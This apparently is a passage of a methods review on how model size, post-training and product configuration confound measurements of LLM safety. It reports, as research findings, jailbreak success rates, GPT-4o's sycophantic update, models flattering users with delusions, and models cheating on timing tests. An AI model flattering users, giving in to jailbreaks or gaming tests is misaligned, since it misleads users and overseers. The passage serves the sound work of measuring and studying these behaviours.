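Deniz and colleagues used three model families to separate the effects of scale and post-training. They state that the models in each family share an architecture and post-training and "differ only in size". They conclude that average scores across all nine areas rise quickly up to about 4 billion parameters and then level off, and that post-training matters more than size beyond that point.

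| Family | 1 billion or less | 2–3 billion | 4 billion | 8–12 billion | 27–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 59.0 | 63.5 | 73.4 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3 | 63.9 | 71.8 | – | 72.8 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 61.1 | – | 65.4 | 69.4 | 70.5 |

Qwen3.5 fits that description well. Llama's scores have mostly levelled off by 3 billion parameters. Gemma 3 gains 4.3 points between 1 and 4 billion and another 5.1 above 4 billion, so any levelling off comes nearer 12 billion. The newer Gemma 4 family, which Deniz and colleagues tested but left out of this comparison, scores 71.4 with its small E4B model and 80.0 at 31 billion.

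The assumption that models in a family share the same post-training is reasonable for Gemma 3, because Google describes one post-training method for the whole family, though the models still differ in tokens per parameter and in the other ways already described. The assumption is wrong for Qwen3, because some of its models are teachers and others are students. The Qwen report that Deniz and colleagues cite is older than Qwen3.5, so it can't establish how Alibaba trained the Qwen3.5 models in the table. The Llama row combines models from three releases, with the two smallest from Llama 3.2, the 8-billion-parameter model from 3.1 and the 70-billion-parameter model from 3.3.

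These problems don't make the plateau an illusion. Qwen3's change of post-training comes well above 4 billion parameters, so it could not cause a bend there. But distillation could also explain a plateau. Students that learn from the same teacher may improve with size until they come close to the teacher's level and have little left to copy. Their scores would then level off, though a better teacher might raise them again.

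The average also combines areas that move in different directions. Between 2 and 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5's score rises from 62.8 to 98.6 for jailbreak resistance and from 37.9 to 68.8 for avoiding false statements. Those two areas account for about three-quarters of the 9.9-point rise in the average. Over the same step, the score on harmful requests falls from 96.3 to 85.2. A size threshold could cause such abrupt changes, but a different training recipe for the two models could produce the same pattern. In Gemma 3, neither jailbreak resistance nor the score on harmful requests improves between 1 and 27 billion parameters. The average rises because the larger models do better in areas such as factual accuracy and fairness.

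### Model size mixed with model generation

In the Llama row, the release changes along with the size. This problem is more serious in *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026), which mainly presents a method for finding the neurons behind particular behaviours but also includes a table on scaling within the Qwen family. The table measures sycophancy by the gap between the scores a model gives to "No" and "Yes" as the first word of its reply. A larger gap is meant to indicate stronger resistance to a user's false claim.

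| Qwen generation | Parameters | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2 billion | 2.59 |
| 3.5 | 4 billion | 6.42 |
| 3 | 4 billion | 13.09 |
| 2.5 | 7 billion | 13.72 |
| 2.5 | 14 billion | 19.34 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that resistance grows roughly with the logarithm of parameter count. However, the smallest model comes from the newest generation and the two largest come from the oldest, so part of the trend could come from older post-training producing wider separations. The two 4-billion-parameter models differ by 6.67, while doubling the size within a generation adds only 3.83 in Qwen3.5 and 5.62 in Qwen2.5.

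A straight line fitted to all five models rises by about 5.8 per doubling, while the average rise within a generation is 4.7. The trend is still upward, since both pairs rise, but two pairs are too few to establish its shape.

The separation also seems unlikely to track sycophancy in conversation. Liu and colleagues had a user challenge correct answers to 30 factual questions. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had five times the separation of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, abandoned its correct answer 60% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the Qwen3.5 model.

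Even models with the same generation number may have different training recipes. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives results for two versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark that measures how often a model's answers win a comparison. The original won 9.5% of the time and an update labelled 2507 won 43.4%, while the original 8-billion-parameter model won 15.5%. Comparing the updated 4-billion model with the original 8-billion one would wrongly suggest that doubling Qwen3's size makes it much worse at chat.

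### Getting more from a released family

Researchers who only have access to released models can start by making a table with one row for each model size. The columns should cover the exact version, the number of training tokens, any teacher model, the stages of post-training, and any differences in architecture. Researchers should write "unknown" where the developer hasn't published the information, because readers can easily take an empty cell to mean "same as the others".

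Plotting results against both parameters and compute can then show whether a bend depends on the choice of axis. Gemma 3's average scores in aiXamine show the following gains per tenfold increase.

| Step in size | Per tenfold increase in parameters | Per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 billion | 7.1 points | 4.8 points |
| 4 to 12 billion | 8.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 12 to 27 billion | 3.1 points | 2.6 points |

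The gain falls by almost two-thirds at the last step when measured by parameters, but by a little over a third when measured by compute. Much of the apparent levelling off therefore comes from Google's decision to train the largest model on few extra tokens.

For distilled models, even the compute axis is incomplete, because 6ND leaves out the teacher's compute. A hypothetical teacher with 100 billion parameters would need 4 × 10²³ operations to process the 2 trillion tokens used to train the smallest Gemma 3 model, at 2 operations per parameter for each token. That is over 30 times the student's own training compute. A small distilled model can therefore look remarkably safe for its compute when much of the result came from the teacher's compute.

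Researchers should at least plot distilled models with a different symbol. Excluding them is cleaner in principle, but it would leave only the two teachers in Qwen3 and no models in Gemma 3. For Qwen3, it makes more sense to exclude the teachers and keep the five students from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These all went through the same distillation process and cover a 23-fold range of sizes. The results would then describe how size affects models that learn from a stronger one, and may not apply to models trained without a teacher.

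The last check is to repeat the comparison in a second family whose recipe changes at different sizes, or not at all. If safety jumps between 14 and 32 billion parameters in Qwen3 but rises smoothly over that range in a family with uniform post-training, the change of recipe is a more likely cause than scale. OLMo 2, which has models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, is a candidate if their post-training datasets are similar enough.

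## Pooling many different models and adjusting for their differences

Most released model families contain only a few sizes, so many researchers pool models from different families. They run one safety test on dozens of models from different developers, then use regression (fitting a line through the data) to estimate how the score changes with size. Pooling avoids the cost of training new models and can include models far larger than those in any controlled suite. But the pooled models differ in much more than size, and researchers have to correct for those differences using only what the developers have published.

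### How a pooled trend can reverse

Take four invented models from two families, where the developer of family B did more safety training.

| Family | Parameters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 billion | 40% |
| A | 8 billion | 44% |
| B | 30 billion | 10% |
| B | 100 billion | 14% |

Within each family, the larger model is 4 percentage points worse, but a straight line through all four data points falls by about 22 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters, which makes larger models look much safer. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

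Giving each family its own intercept, or starting level, recovers the rise. The regression becomes

y = α_f + β log₁₀ N

where *y* is the attack success rate, *N* the number of parameters, α_f the intercept for family *f*, and β a slope that both families share. Fitting it amounts to subtracting each family's averages before drawing the line. In family A, the attack success rates become −2 and +2, and the logarithms of size become −0.21 and +0.21. In family B, the rates are again −2 and +2, and the logarithms are −0.26 and +0.26. Multiplying each rate by its logarithm and adding the results gives 1.90, the squared logarithms add up to 0.227, and dividing one by the other gives β = 8.3. Attack success therefore rises by about 8 points per tenfold increase in size, and family B's intercept is 39 points lower than family A's.

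The pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope within families (+8.3) and the slope between the family averages (−28.6). The weights depend on how much of the variation in size is within families and how much is between them. Here 83% is between families, so the pooled slope mostly describes the difference between two developers. Readers of any pooled study can ask how much of the variation in size is between developers.

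Family intercepts remove only what is constant within a family. If family B's developer gave the 100-billion model extra safety training, the slope of 8.3 would still include the effect of that training. The 39-point gap is also an extrapolation, because the two families have no sizes in common.

### When the family adjustment does nothing

Nakao and Takemoto used this design in their hospital robot study. They regressed the violation rate of 45 open models from four families on size and release date, with a random intercept for each family. A random intercept treats the differences between families as draws from a common distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of size lowered the violation rate by 10.5 points, and a release date one standard deviation later lowered it by 13.0 points.

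The estimated spread between families was zero, so every family gets the same intercept and the result matches a regression with no family terms. The size effect is therefore adjusted for release date but, in practice, not for family. A random intercept with zero spread would reproduce the misleading 22-point fall in the example of the four invented models.

Nakao and Takemoto suggest that size and release date largely explain the differences between families. They also point out that the Llama models kept high violation rates even at 70 billion parameters, which they attribute to training data and alignment methods. These two explanations are in tension, and they acknowledge that four families are too few to decide between them. Giving each family its own fixed intercept would be a useful check and would add only three coefficients.

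### Studies that compare sizes within families

*HarmBench* (2024), a widely used set of harmful requests, included an early comparison of this kind. It tested 33 models and compared sizes within six model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. It found no correlation between size and robustness within families but large differences between them, and concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

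The differences between families are strong evidence that something other than size matters. The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence that size has no effect, because a study covering a tenfold range with a few sizes per family could easily miss a rise like the 4 points in the invented example.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, January 2026) reports a larger comparison by a team at Huawei. The team tested 32 open models from thirteen families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on about 22,000 prompts from five safety datasets, including HarmBench. An automated judge classified each response nine times, and the team used the majority classification. For each model, they took the worst result on each dataset across several kinds of attack, then averaged the five results.

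They found no consistent relationship between size and safety. Gemma became safer with size, while GPT-OSS (OpenAI's open models), Qwen, Llama and the models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 became less safe. These conclusions come from a scatter plot, without a regression or an estimate of uncertainty.

The sample could not have supported much more. Seven of the thirteen families appear at only one size, so they cannot show how attack success changes with size within a family. Gemma, GPT-OSS and Llama appear at two sizes each. Qwen2.5 appears at more, but the study used chat models at 3 and 7 billion parameters and base models at 14 and 32 billion. A rise in attack success over that range could simply reflect the base models' lack of safety training.

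Even the direction of the effect can depend on a setting. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering or answer immediately, and Li, Zhen and colleagues measured both modes on one of the five datasets.

| Qwen3 model | Attack success with reasoning | Attack success without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| 32 billion | 21.9% | 7.0% |

The larger model did worse than the smaller one with reasoning switched on, but slightly better with it off. Models with two modes faced the attacks in both, which gave the attacks more chances to succeed, and the overall score keeps only the worst result. That could make these models look less safe than ones with a single mode.

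The R1-distilled group has a different problem. Its members share a teaching method but started from different models, including Qwen2.5-Math at 7 billion parameters, ordinary Qwen2.5 at 14 and 32 billion, and a Llama chat model at 70 billion. A trend across this group therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of the starting model. *SafeChain* (2025) reports the opposite trend, with safety improving from the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model up to R1 itself. That result doesn't isolate size either, because R1 is the teacher rather than another distilled model, and the tests differed too.

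### Models that share a base

Pooled samples often contain several versions of one model. Of the 46 open models in Nakao and Takemoto's sample, 14 were medical models, each fine-tuned from a general-purpose Llama, Qwen or Gemma model. Versions of one base model are not fully independent observations, and their shared base can also be a confounder. For example, if developers fine-tune mostly large models and the large models come from a safer base, fine-tuning will appear to improve safety.

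Comparing each medical model with its own general-purpose counterpart removes that problem, because the two have the same size and pretraining. On average, the medical versions broke the rules 3.4 percentage points less often, but only 7 of the 14 improved, and the average difference could easily be due to chance. Google's MedGemma broke the rules more often than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and less often at 27 billion. The effect of medical training may depend on size, but one pair at each size isn't enough to show that it does in general.

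Li, Zhen and colleagues used the same kind of pairing to study distillation. On one dataset, one kind of attack succeeded 7.9% of the time against Llama's 70-billion-parameter chat model before distillation from R1 and 58.6% of the time after it. The model's size did not change, so size cannot explain the increase. The researchers describe the loss of safety in distilled models as systematic, although distillation made two of the other models more resistant to the same kind of attack.

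Pairing models that share a base cannot estimate the effect of size, because every version of a base model normally has the same number of parameters. An intercept for each base would therefore remove all the variation in size. To study size and fine-tuning together, a researcher needs models of several sizes with the same fine-tuning.

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment closer to that. The researchers gave four chat models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families additional preference training against attacks. Before this training, the bigger models were significantly safer. But after 1,000 training examples, Llama's 8-billion-parameter model was safer than Qwen's 72-billion-parameter one.

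A regression with only a size term and family intercepts would miss this, because the same training helped one family much more than the other. It would also need an interaction between family and training. The researchers searched both developers' technical reports but found no difference that could explain the gap. A family intercept can absorb such a difference even when its cause is unknown.

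### Building a capability score

Another approach adjusts for what the models can do. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to check whether a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

They started with 26 chat models and 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. They rescaled each test so that its average across models was 0 and its standard deviation 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that varies most between models, which became the capability score. If there were only two tests, and they were positively correlated, the weights would be equal, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score (1 + 1) / √2, or 1.41. With all 12 tests, the scores ran from −7.56 for a Qwen model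 with 0.5 billion parameters to 4.85 for Mistral's largest model. The capability score accounted for 71% of the variation in the test results.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, with scores oriented so that higher always meant safer, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They repeated this with training compute in place of capability, using 6ND to estimate compute where no published estimate existed.

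| Property tested | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is morally acceptable | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Avoiding bias when information is missing | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.67 |
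| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

About half of the safety benchmarks examined correlated closely with capability. The first three rows are about as closely tied to general ability as the ability tests are to one another (an average correlation of 0.68). More capable chat models were also more sycophantic and contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

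These correlations pool all the models without family terms, so they can reverse as in the invented example. If the 26 chat models were independent, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.39 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the jailbreak correlation does not. The true threshold is higher because some of the models are related, including eight from Qwen1.5. The correlations near 0.8 are much harder to attribute to chance.

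A rank correlation also ignores how much the score changes. If every model scored between 70% and 71% on a test but their ranking by score matched their ranking by capability exactly, the correlation would be 1. Ren and colleagues recommend looking at the slope as well, and they found one ethics benchmark on which scores hardly changed across models.

The correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks also differed by type of model: it was −0.79 among 27 base models and −0.31 among chat models. Post-training may have weakened the link, though the two samples are not identical. Ren and colleagues advise rechecking these correlations as training methods change, which is worth doing now because their newest models date from 2024.

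### Whether to adjust for capability

A more capable model can score better on a safety test without being better at what the test is meant to measure. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is a clear example. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But the first scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the second looks better calibrated only because it is right more often.

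Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score. The correlation fell to 0.20 when they measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy. They prefer benchmarks like this, which leave ability out by design, to statistical adjustments, because researchers tend to drop the adjustments in later work.

*HarmBench* similarly counts an attack as successful if the model attempts the harmful task, even when the result is wrong, as with faulty code for malicious software. The exception is copyrighted text, which the model must reproduce. On that task, attack success rose in the largest models, and the developers suspect that smaller models could not remember the text.

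In other cases, ability is how size changes safety. Suppose that a tenfold increase in size raises the capability score by 2, that each point of capability lowers accidents by 3 percentage points, and that size also raises accidents by 1 point in some other way. The total effect is

1 + 2 × (−3) = −5

A regression of accidents on size alone would show the 5-point fall. Adding capability to the regression would leave a 1-point rise. Someone deciding whether to use the larger model needs the total effect, while someone asking whether size does anything apart from improving capability needs the effect adjusted for capability.

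Comparing models of equal ability can still be informative. In the robot planning study, Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and a DeepSeek reasoning model each produced working plans for over 99% of tasks. Among the working plans, 81.4% of GPT-5's were safe, compared with 56.7% of the DeepSeek model's. Planning ability cannot explain this gap, so the difference must come from training or some other feature of the models.

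Adjustment can also introduce bias. In Ren and colleagues' data, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.72 for capability and a Qwen model with 72 billion scored 0.76. A regression that holds capability fixed estimates the effect of size by comparing pairs like this one. But a large model that is only as capable as a small one was probably trained less effectively. If its developer also did less safety work, the regression will wrongly attribute the resulting difference in safety to size.

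The data may also contain too little information to separate the effects of capability and training compute. Among the base models in *Safetywashing*, the two had a rank correlation of 0.965. If their ordinary correlation were equally high, including both in one regression would make the uncertainty about compute's effect nearly four times as large as if they were uncorrelated (1/√(1 − 0.965²) ≈ 3.8). An adjusted effect close to zero could then mean either that compute has little effect of its own or that the estimate is too imprecise to detect a larger one.

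I would therefore first report the estimate that doesn't adjust for capability, since it answers the question most people mean when they ask whether larger models are safer. I would report the adjusted estimate beside it and explain how the researcher thinks capability affects the safety results. If capability only helps models pass the test without making them safer, a better test is preferable to either estimate.

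## Comparing proprietary models whose sizes and updates are not disclosed

Researchers who pool open models can put a parameter count beside each score, but developers of proprietary models usually don't disclose one. Outsiders reach these models through a chat website or an API, which lets a program send prompts and receive replies. They test a named product that may include a model, a system prompt (instructions the developer places before every conversation), filters that block some requests or answers, a router that sends some requests to a different model, and a setting for how much the model reasons before answering. The developer can change any of these without changing the product's name.

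### One model with two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as one model with identical weights (the trained parameters) and different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra filters in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those filters for vetted organisations. A researcher who plotted them as two models would have two safety results for a single size.

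One name can also cover two models. The earlier Fable 5 automatically passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If a share *q* of the test prompts goes to the second model, the product's refusal rate is

R = (1 − q) × R₁ + q × R₂

where R₁ is the main model's refusal rate on the prompts it answers and R₂ is the second model's rate on the rest. Suppose those rates are 70% and 95%. Passing on 40% of the prompts gives an overall rate of 80%. If the developer widens the router's net to 60% and the two rates stay the same, the product refuses 85%, although neither model has changed.

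The system prompt also affects test results. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its chat website, claude.ai, improved the results. Whether the new model looks worse than its predecessors could therefore depend on where researchers test it.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, measured a gap of this kind at OpenAI. They had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, and ran every scenario with GPT-4o and GPT-5 on both the ChatGPT website and the API. Two research assistants graded each reply for bad behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing the delusion. GPT-4o's score for bad behaviour was nearly twice as high through the API as on the website, while GPT-5's was slightly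 lower through the API. On the website, GPT-4o's score was three times GPT-5's. Through the API, the ratio must have been roughly six or more, so a study using only the API would have exaggerated the improvement that ChatGPT's users saw.

OpenAI offers those API versions specifically for evaluating the website's models, so the gap probably comes from something outside the model itself. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because each combination had just 14 conversations and the graders agreed only moderately.

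### What changed in ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT then used. The table gives results from the revised version of the study.

| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composites | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
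| Code that passed its tests as returned | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code that passed after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Sensitive questions answered under a jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* critiqued the first version of the study, which many people had taken as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. It pointed out that the June model had started adding formatting marks that stopped its code from running, and that the researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct. When they checked this for the revision, GPT-4's score rose between March and June. The new format could break software that relied on the old one, but it was not evidence of a lost ability.

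The arithmetic result also needs care because the original test contained only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The critics added 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30 and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that all the versions were equally bad at the task.

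Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers drawn from all those between 1,000 and 20,000. Roughly 95% of the composites in that range have a prime factor below 30, which makes them much easier to recognise. The March model could therefore score 84% and still do poorly on the critics' harder numbers. The June model also no longer wrote out its steps when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the prompt did not ask for steps, accuracy fell by about 9 points between the two versions instead of 33, so most of the decline came from a change in how the model responded to that instruction.

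The safety results are more relevant to size. In March, GPT-4 answered 21 of the 100 sensitive questions and GPT-3.5 answered 2, so the more capable model looked less safe. By June the figures were 5 and 8. Chance could explain the small gap in June but is unlikely to explain the one in March. A researcher comparing the two models would therefore have found a clear disadvantage for GPT-4 in March but not in June.

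Random variation can't explain all of the drift. On an opinion survey, two runs of the March version of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%, but the March and June versions disagreed with each other on 27%. Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether the models had improved overall, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

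### Updates without a new name

The 2023 versions were dated, and researchers could request either one through the API. ChatGPT users could not choose between versions of GPT-4o in April 2025, when an update made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company introduced the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the system prompt late on the 27th to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on the 28th. In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" referred to the old model, the updated model, the updated model with a different system prompt, and then the old model again.

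OpenAI thinks several changes combined to make GPT-4o more sycophantic. One was an extra reward during training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. These were changes to post-training, so the model's size probably stayed the same. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and its account includes no before-and-after scores, so we know that the model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same, but not by how much. OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, so a graph with one point for GPT-4o would need a label identifying the version.

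How often does this happen elsewhere? Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each being one model offered by one provider. They recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible first tokens of its reply and flagged shifts far outside an endpoint's normal range. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrived independently at that rate, a three-month study of ten endpoints would have an 88% chance of including at least one:

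1 − e^(−0.86 × 0.25 × 10) ≈ 0.88

However, the rate of detected changes differs between providers. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, where they would have detected about six at the average rate. Their method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Two providers they contacted declined to share details.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open models hosted by companies. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at 8. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. Anyone using that endpoint to study size without knowing about the switch would have recorded half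 the true number of parameters.

A model's behaviour can change enough between tests to reverse a conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results with an earlier project's August run of the same 14 scenarios. Through the API, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, and roughly the reverse in October. GPT-4o, which both projects tested, had hardly changed, so a difference in method is a less likely explanation. The GPT-5 endpoint's name ended in "latest", so OpenAI could put a newer model behind it.

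### Substitutes for size

Developers publish very little about the training compute of their 2026 frontier models. The training section of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which is more than 200 pages long, describes the data sources, cleaning methods and broad stages of training, but gives no parameter count, token count or compute figure. Researchers who want to plot a trend against model size therefore have to use another variable for the horizontal axis.

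Release date is easy to find, and it is useful to customers who want to know whether newer products behave better. It is a poor measure of size, because a new product can be smaller than the one it replaces. In the hospital robot study, violations were more closely related to release date than to parameter count, so using date in place of size would probably have exaggerated the effect of size.

Price is also an unreliable guide to a model's size, even though larger models generally cost more to run. Sellers choose their own margins, and the cost of a task depends on how many tokens the model uses to finish it. For example, the technology site tbreak reports that Fable 5.1 has the same token prices as Fable 5, at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. But Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 matches or exceeds Fable 5 on multi-step coding tests at roughly half the cost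 per task. A researcher who inferred size from price per token would conclude that it hadn't changed, while one who used price per task would conclude that it had halved. Price can support a claim about how much safety a buyer gets for the same money.

Outside estimates of compute come closer to the quantity of interest. One method multiplies the hardware by the time it ran:

C ≈ chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × training time

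Suppose a developer used 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% of their peak for 90 days. Training would take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. An outsider who knows only that the developer used 25,000 to 100,000 chips for 60 to 120 days would estimate between 5 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ operations, an eightfold range. The estimate may also omit an undisclosed amount of reinforcement learning.

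Errors of this kind tend to flatten a trend. If the errors are random and unrelated to true compute, the measured slope is approximately

true slope × σ² / (σ² + ε²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of true compute across the models and ε is the standard deviation of the errors on the same scale. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, which corresponds to a typical error of a factor of two, a true rise of 5 points per tenfold increase in compute would appear as 3.7. Estimates like these can distinguish models whose compute differs a hundredfold, but not close competitors. And if the estimator has inferred compute partly from benchmark scores, the axis has become a measure of capability.

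Researchers can compute capability indices, such as the score that Ren and colleagues built, without undisclosed information from the developer. That score followed training compute very closely among open base models, but it can't be used to infer the scale of a commercial product, because distillation, better post-training and longer reasoning can all raise ability without adding parameters. An index can support the claim that more capable products are safer, or less safe, which is often what a regulator wants to know. The capability and safety scores should come from the same configuration, so a capability result from Mythos should not be paired with a refusal rate from Fable, even though the weights are identical.

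### What Google DeepMind could separate

A developer can compare versions of its model that outsiders never see. In 2026, members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They applied supervised fine-tuning, the usual first stage of post-training, to the pretrained-only versions, using Gemini's own mixture of example responses. They then compared these versions with the finished models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

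Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compares the two kinds of model on unsafe answers to harmful requests, unnecessary refusals, decisions in ethical dilemmas, signs that the model knew it was in a test, and cheating on the timing when asked to speed up a program. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. They report remarkably similar results for both kinds of model and conclude that pretraining and SFT together produce most of Gemini's safety properties. The researchers had not expected this, and they caution that it may not hold for other model families or for future versions of Gemini.

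One commenter asked how the models behaved after pretraining alone. Without that comparison, the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT, so the title claims more than the design can support. Another wondered whether Google's reinforcement learning for safety is weak, in which case the finding would describe only Google's methods. The same commenter suggested the tests might miss the properties that reinforcement learning affects. Others asked whether the SFT used the same data and settings as the real products, and whether it included training on the outputs of a model that had been given a system prompt.

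If the example responses came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, the student could have acquired some of the effects of that training by imitation. The later training stages could also have had effects that cancelled out, with one part making the model more inclined to cheat and another correcting it. The experiment is still good evidence that, on these tests, the net effect of Gemini's later stages is small.

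Outsiders can compare only the finished Pro with the finished Flash, and statistical adjustment cannot recover a training stage that the developer has kept private. Some invited testers have more access. For example, Anthropic gives external evaluators versions of its models with and without harmlessness training, which ordinary customers cannot get.

### Running the comparison

Researchers should request a dated version whenever the developer offers one. The 2025 monitoring study detected no change in OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o between June and December 2025. Some model names, such as claude-fable-5-1, don't include a date, so researchers should record the time of every request.

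Even model versions identified by date can become unavailable. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested how often three successive releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted to persuade people on harmful topics. On physical violence and the sexual assault of minors, the newest release's attempt rate was about 50 percentage points lower than that of earlier versions. Google had been phasing out those earlier versions as it released each replacement. If researchers save the full text of every reply, they can later grade old and new answers together, even if the old versions can no longer be run.

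Each round of testing should also include a reference model that cannot have changed. The best choice is an open model that the researcher has downloaded and runs with the same software every time, since the monitoring studies found that hosted copies of open models change too. Suppose a product's refusal rate falls from 90% to 84% between two rounds, while the reference model's falls from 88% to 85%. The estimated change in the product is then

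(84 − 90) − (85 − 88) = −3 points

The fall in the reference model's results must come from chance or from the test, perhaps because a provider updated the model used as an automated grader. Kirgis and colleagues reduced the risk of such a change by using a date-stamped version of GPT-5 as their grader.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends testing an unchanged model twice before looking for drift, and stating the smallest shift the test could detect. He also advises testing with reasoning both on and off. He fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share increased. Comparing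 two products at their default settings could miss a difference like this, or produce a misleading one if the defaults differ.

The log should therefore include the reasoning setting, the interface, the system prompt, the length limit and the temperature (how randomly the model chooses among likely tokens). It should also record any notice that a filter blocked a reply or that another model answered. Such notices may be missing, and a single reply seldom reveals a substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) offers a statistical test that checks a batch of replies for ones the named model would be unlikely to write. When another model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test requires calculating how likely the named model was to write each reply, so it suits hosted open models better than proprietary ones.

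Where access allows, researchers should run the same prompts with and without the filters. For example, they could compare Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but different safeguards, to measure the effect of those safeguards. Most outsiders can't do that, but they can count filter blocks separately from refusals the model writes. They should also check which configuration a developer's published figures describe, since Anthropic tests Mythos to measure what the model can do and Fable to see what the public will experience.

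Researchers should report results for the products as tested. They might report that product A, tested under a given name and settings on given dates, complied with 12% of a set of harmful requests, and that product B complied with 7%. These rates are enough to help a customer choose between the products. To say that B complied less often because it is larger, researchers would also need to know both models' sizes and how their developers trained them.

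## Varying model size and preference training independently

Researchers who train their own models can decide what post-training each size receives, so they don't have to infer it from a developer's reports. They can make the most of this control with a crossed design, in which every model size receives every amount of preference training, including none. The results show the effect of size, the effect of preference training and the interaction between them.

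### Four models and one interaction

Suppose a team tests two invented models before and after the same preference training and records how often each gives a harmful answer.

| | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without preference training | 20% | 22% | +2 points |
| With preference training | 18% | 6% | −12 points |
| Effect of training | −2 points | −16 points | −14 points |

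The interaction is in the bottom right corner. Preference training lowers harmful answers by 2 points in the small model and 16 in the large one, a difference of −14. Subtracting the effect of size without preference training from the effect of size with it also gives −14.

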